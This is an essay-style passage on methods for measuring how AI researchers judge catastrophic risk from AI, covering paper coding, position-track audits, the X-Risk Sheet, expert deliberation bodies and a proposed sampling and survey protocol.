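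AI Impacts already surveys AI authors, so it could compare their answers with their papers fairly cheaply. But researchers would have to know which paper belongs to which respondent, and people at AI companies might answer less frankly as a result. Most authors probably wouldn't reply, but the resulting bias would be easier to check than in an ordinary survey, because researchers could also read the non-respondents' papers. If 5% of respondents' papers warned of catastrophe but only 1% of non-respondents' papers did, worried authors would probably be over-represented.

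### Reading only position papers

Coders could instead read position papers, which must defend a view about the field and need not present a new method. NeurIPS and ICML both have tracks for them. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) audited 191 submissions, 113 accepted and 78 rejected.

A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read each paper's full text three times, and the team kept the majority answer. It sorted the papers by their main type of claim:

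| Type of claim | What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Proposes a change to an existing practice | 143 (74.9%) |
| Normative | Argues that the field should take a new direction | 33 (17.3%) |
| Descriptive | Describes the state of the field | 11 (5.8%) |
| Predictive | Makes a testable forecast | 4 (2.1%) |

A second model agreed on 85% of these labels, but it had seen the first model's answers. A human coder who hadn't seen them agreed on 81%. If that person used the four labels in about the same proportions as the model did, chance alone would produce 60% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.53. That is only moderate agreement, even though a position paper should make its main claim unusually easy to find.

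Yang and colleagues did not code for catastrophic risk. Only one of the 191 titles they list mentions existential risk, *Humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment*. Reading the papers might show that a few others take a position on it. *AI safety should prioritize the future of work*, for example, sounds like a claim about priorities. But most of the papers are about other matters, such as faulty benchmarks, so requiring authors to take a position doesn't get them to take one on catastrophic risk. Self-selection may also be stronger in position papers than in ordinary papers, since people write them about things they care about.

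Some of the tracks' rejected submissions are public, so a study could check whether reviewers turn away one side more often, although the record leaves out papers that authors withdrew or that editors rejected without review. The audit gives no sign that reviewers dislike ambitious claims. They accepted 64% of the normative papers in the sample and 59% of the reformist ones.

Only one of the 191 papers explicitly said what observation would undermine its position. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring such a sentence in every position paper. In a paper on catastrophic risk, that sentence would help readers judge whether the author's view depends on evidence that could change.

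### A standard form

A conference could also ask every author the same questions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a form of this kind, the X-Risk Sheet, for safety papers. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work might make future AI systems safer, including one in which authors describe a scenario where the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Six are about whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities, and the last is for other comments.

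With a completed sheet, coders don't have to guess whether a paper relates to existential risk. Without one, a coder might well count *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) as silent, but according to its sheet, better forecasts could improve decisions, reduce conflict and so make weaponised AI less likely.

The sheet would be a poor measure of opinion, though. Its first question is how the work is "intended to reduce existential risks from advanced AI systems", which assumes that such risks exist and that the author wants to reduce them. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could say so only under "other". That is fine in a planning tool for safety researchers, but a count of completed sheets would find almost unanimous endorsement of those assumptions.

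It doesn't seem to have caught on either. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes one, but examples after mid-2023 are hard to find. A workshop announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Prizes may well produce better explanations, but they also give unconvinced authors a reason to write them.

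A form for measuring opinion would have to be neutral and compulsory. It could give the statement and offer four answers: agree, disagree, undecided and prefer not to say. Most authors would probably comply, judging by the NeurIPS impact statements and the limitations sections at language processing conferences. But if the answers were public, authors might choose whatever was safest for their careers, so an anonymous survey would better measure what they believe.

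### Coding the reasons

Two authors can reach the same conclusion for very different reasons. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It classifies "survival stories", in which humanity survives because one of the premises is false.

Coders could record which premises each paper accepts or denies. Thorstad's argument about limits to AI growth bears on the first premise, and a paper that expects developers to keep powerful systems under control denies the second.

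Suppose author A gives a 10% probability to the first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, and 50% to the second. Author B gives 50% to the first and 10% to the second. Both put the risk at 5%. If new evidence convinced them that the first premise was certain, A's estimate would rise to 50% and B's only to 10%. Someone counting verdicts would record the two as in complete agreement.

The review by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute is cataloguing such reasons in the form of threat models, which are accounts of the steps that could lead to an existential catastrophe. The team registered its protocol in advance, searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum (a website for research on alignment), and asked experts to suggest anything missing. In May 2026 the team was still collecting documents and had no results. The review is the first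 stage of a project that aims to identify gaps and disagreements and work towards a consensus among researchers.

A catalogue like this could show whether a hundred papers expressing concern rely on a hundred different arguments or on the same three, but not how many researchers accept each argument. The inclusion rules also require a document to develop or classify threat models, so a paper arguing against one might not qualify. If the project later seeks a consensus, its researchers will need to bring in those critics separately.

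Reviews of AI risks in general have a related limitation. They show what people write about, but a document can discuss a risk at length in order to dismiss it. Slattery and colleagues coded which of seven domains of risk each document examined, and found that the average document covered 67% of them. Uuk and colleagues recorded how academic papers describe systemic risks without judging whether the risks are plausible.

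### Having experts deliberate

In all of these designs, researchers work alone and somebody else adds up the results. Experts could instead examine the evidence together and write down what they agree on. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, one of the 191 papers in the audit of position tracks, Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS organise this. He argues that AI policy has processes for producing evidence and some for summarising it, but none for forming a consensus.

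His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. As he describes it, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, disciplines and gender. The authors discuss the evidence until they reach a reasoned agreement, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms for ranges of probability. They may also set out rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

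Deliberation deals with several faults of abstract coding. Participants can agree on what "catastrophe" means, have to address the same question, and hear objections from people they would never cite. But the choice of participants can still determine the result. Bommasani also acknowledges that groups agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached, so they may leave out or play down extreme possibilities. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

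To the objection that AI researchers are too divided for this, Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people with opposing views can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce an uncertainty. This is plausible, but his examples are the questions of which safety tests to trust and which AI models a law should cover. Agreement on either would be weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

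His suggested pilots include a standing working group, a track for papers that help form a consensus, and debates at the conference, with surveys before and after it. The surveys could be especially useful because if people on both sides changed their minds after hearing the arguments, that would be some evidence that their views respond to reasons and don't just reflect which community they joined.

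*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence on the most capable AI systems, with contributions from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report is meant to help with an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

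The *International AI Safety Report 2026* can report a disagreement without having to resolve it. It says that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more informative than a vague compromise, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

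A newer UN panel of 40 members included only findings with broad scientific consensus in its preliminary report of July 2026, a stricter rule, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes the co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science can't guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This is close to the possibility statement, and requiring consensus favours such weak statements. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two bodies counts for less than it would if different people led them.

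Experts who disagree about probabilities may still agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a priority, and a researcher can support that work because nobody knows how large the risk is.

### A protocol

The best affordable study would probably combine a careful count with a survey of the same authors:

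| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Statement | Uses the worth-working-on statement, with a threshold of a million deaths for a catastrophe. Publishes the statement, codebook and calculations before collecting any papers. |
| Sample | Draws 3,000 papers from one year at random within each research community: 500 on safety, 500 on ethics and 2,000 on everything else. |
| Text | Gives coders the full text without names, affiliations or acknowledgements. |
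| Coding | Has two people code every paper independently and a third settle disagreements. Reports kappa from before any discussion. |
| Results | Gives the silent share first, then the numbers that endorse, reject or express uncertainty, separately for each community. |
| Survey | Asks one randomly chosen author of each paper where the paper stands and what they personally think. |

Safety and ethics papers each made up roughly 6% of Silva's corpus in 2025, so a simple random sample would contain fewer than 200 of each. To get enough of both, the team could draw a fixed number of papers from each community. It would then have to weight each community's result by its real size to describe the whole field.

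The remaining papers still need the largest sample, because a few positions among them could change the total. If coders found no positions in a sample of 2,000, as many as about 0.15% of the remaining papers could still contain one, or 0.13% of the whole field. With a sample of only 500, the limit would be about 0.5% of the field, nearly as much as the safety papers would contribute if a tenth of them endorsed the statement.

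At 20 minutes per paper, two coders would need a total of about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person. A language model could code the papers faster, and would be useful as a check, but the human coders shouldn't see its answers until they have finished. Ideally, one coder should be worried about catastrophic risk and the other sceptical, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The coders should start with a pilot of about 100 papers, including some known to take a position, and rewrite the codebook if their agreement, measured by kappa, is low.

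If a tenth of the authors replied, the survey would have about 300 answers. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points for the 200 authors outside safety and ethics, and 14 for each group of 50, before allowing for any bias in who replied. Payment and a very short questionnaire might raise the response rate. Two extra questions would be worth the space: why the paper doesn't mention catastrophe, if it doesn't, and whether the author already held their view when they chose their research topic. Authors may misremember which came first, but asking them is the most direct way to find out about self-selection.

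The team should also decide in advance what would count as a consensus, such as agreement from at least 80% of respondents in every community. Otherwise each side could choose the percentage that suited it after seeing the results.
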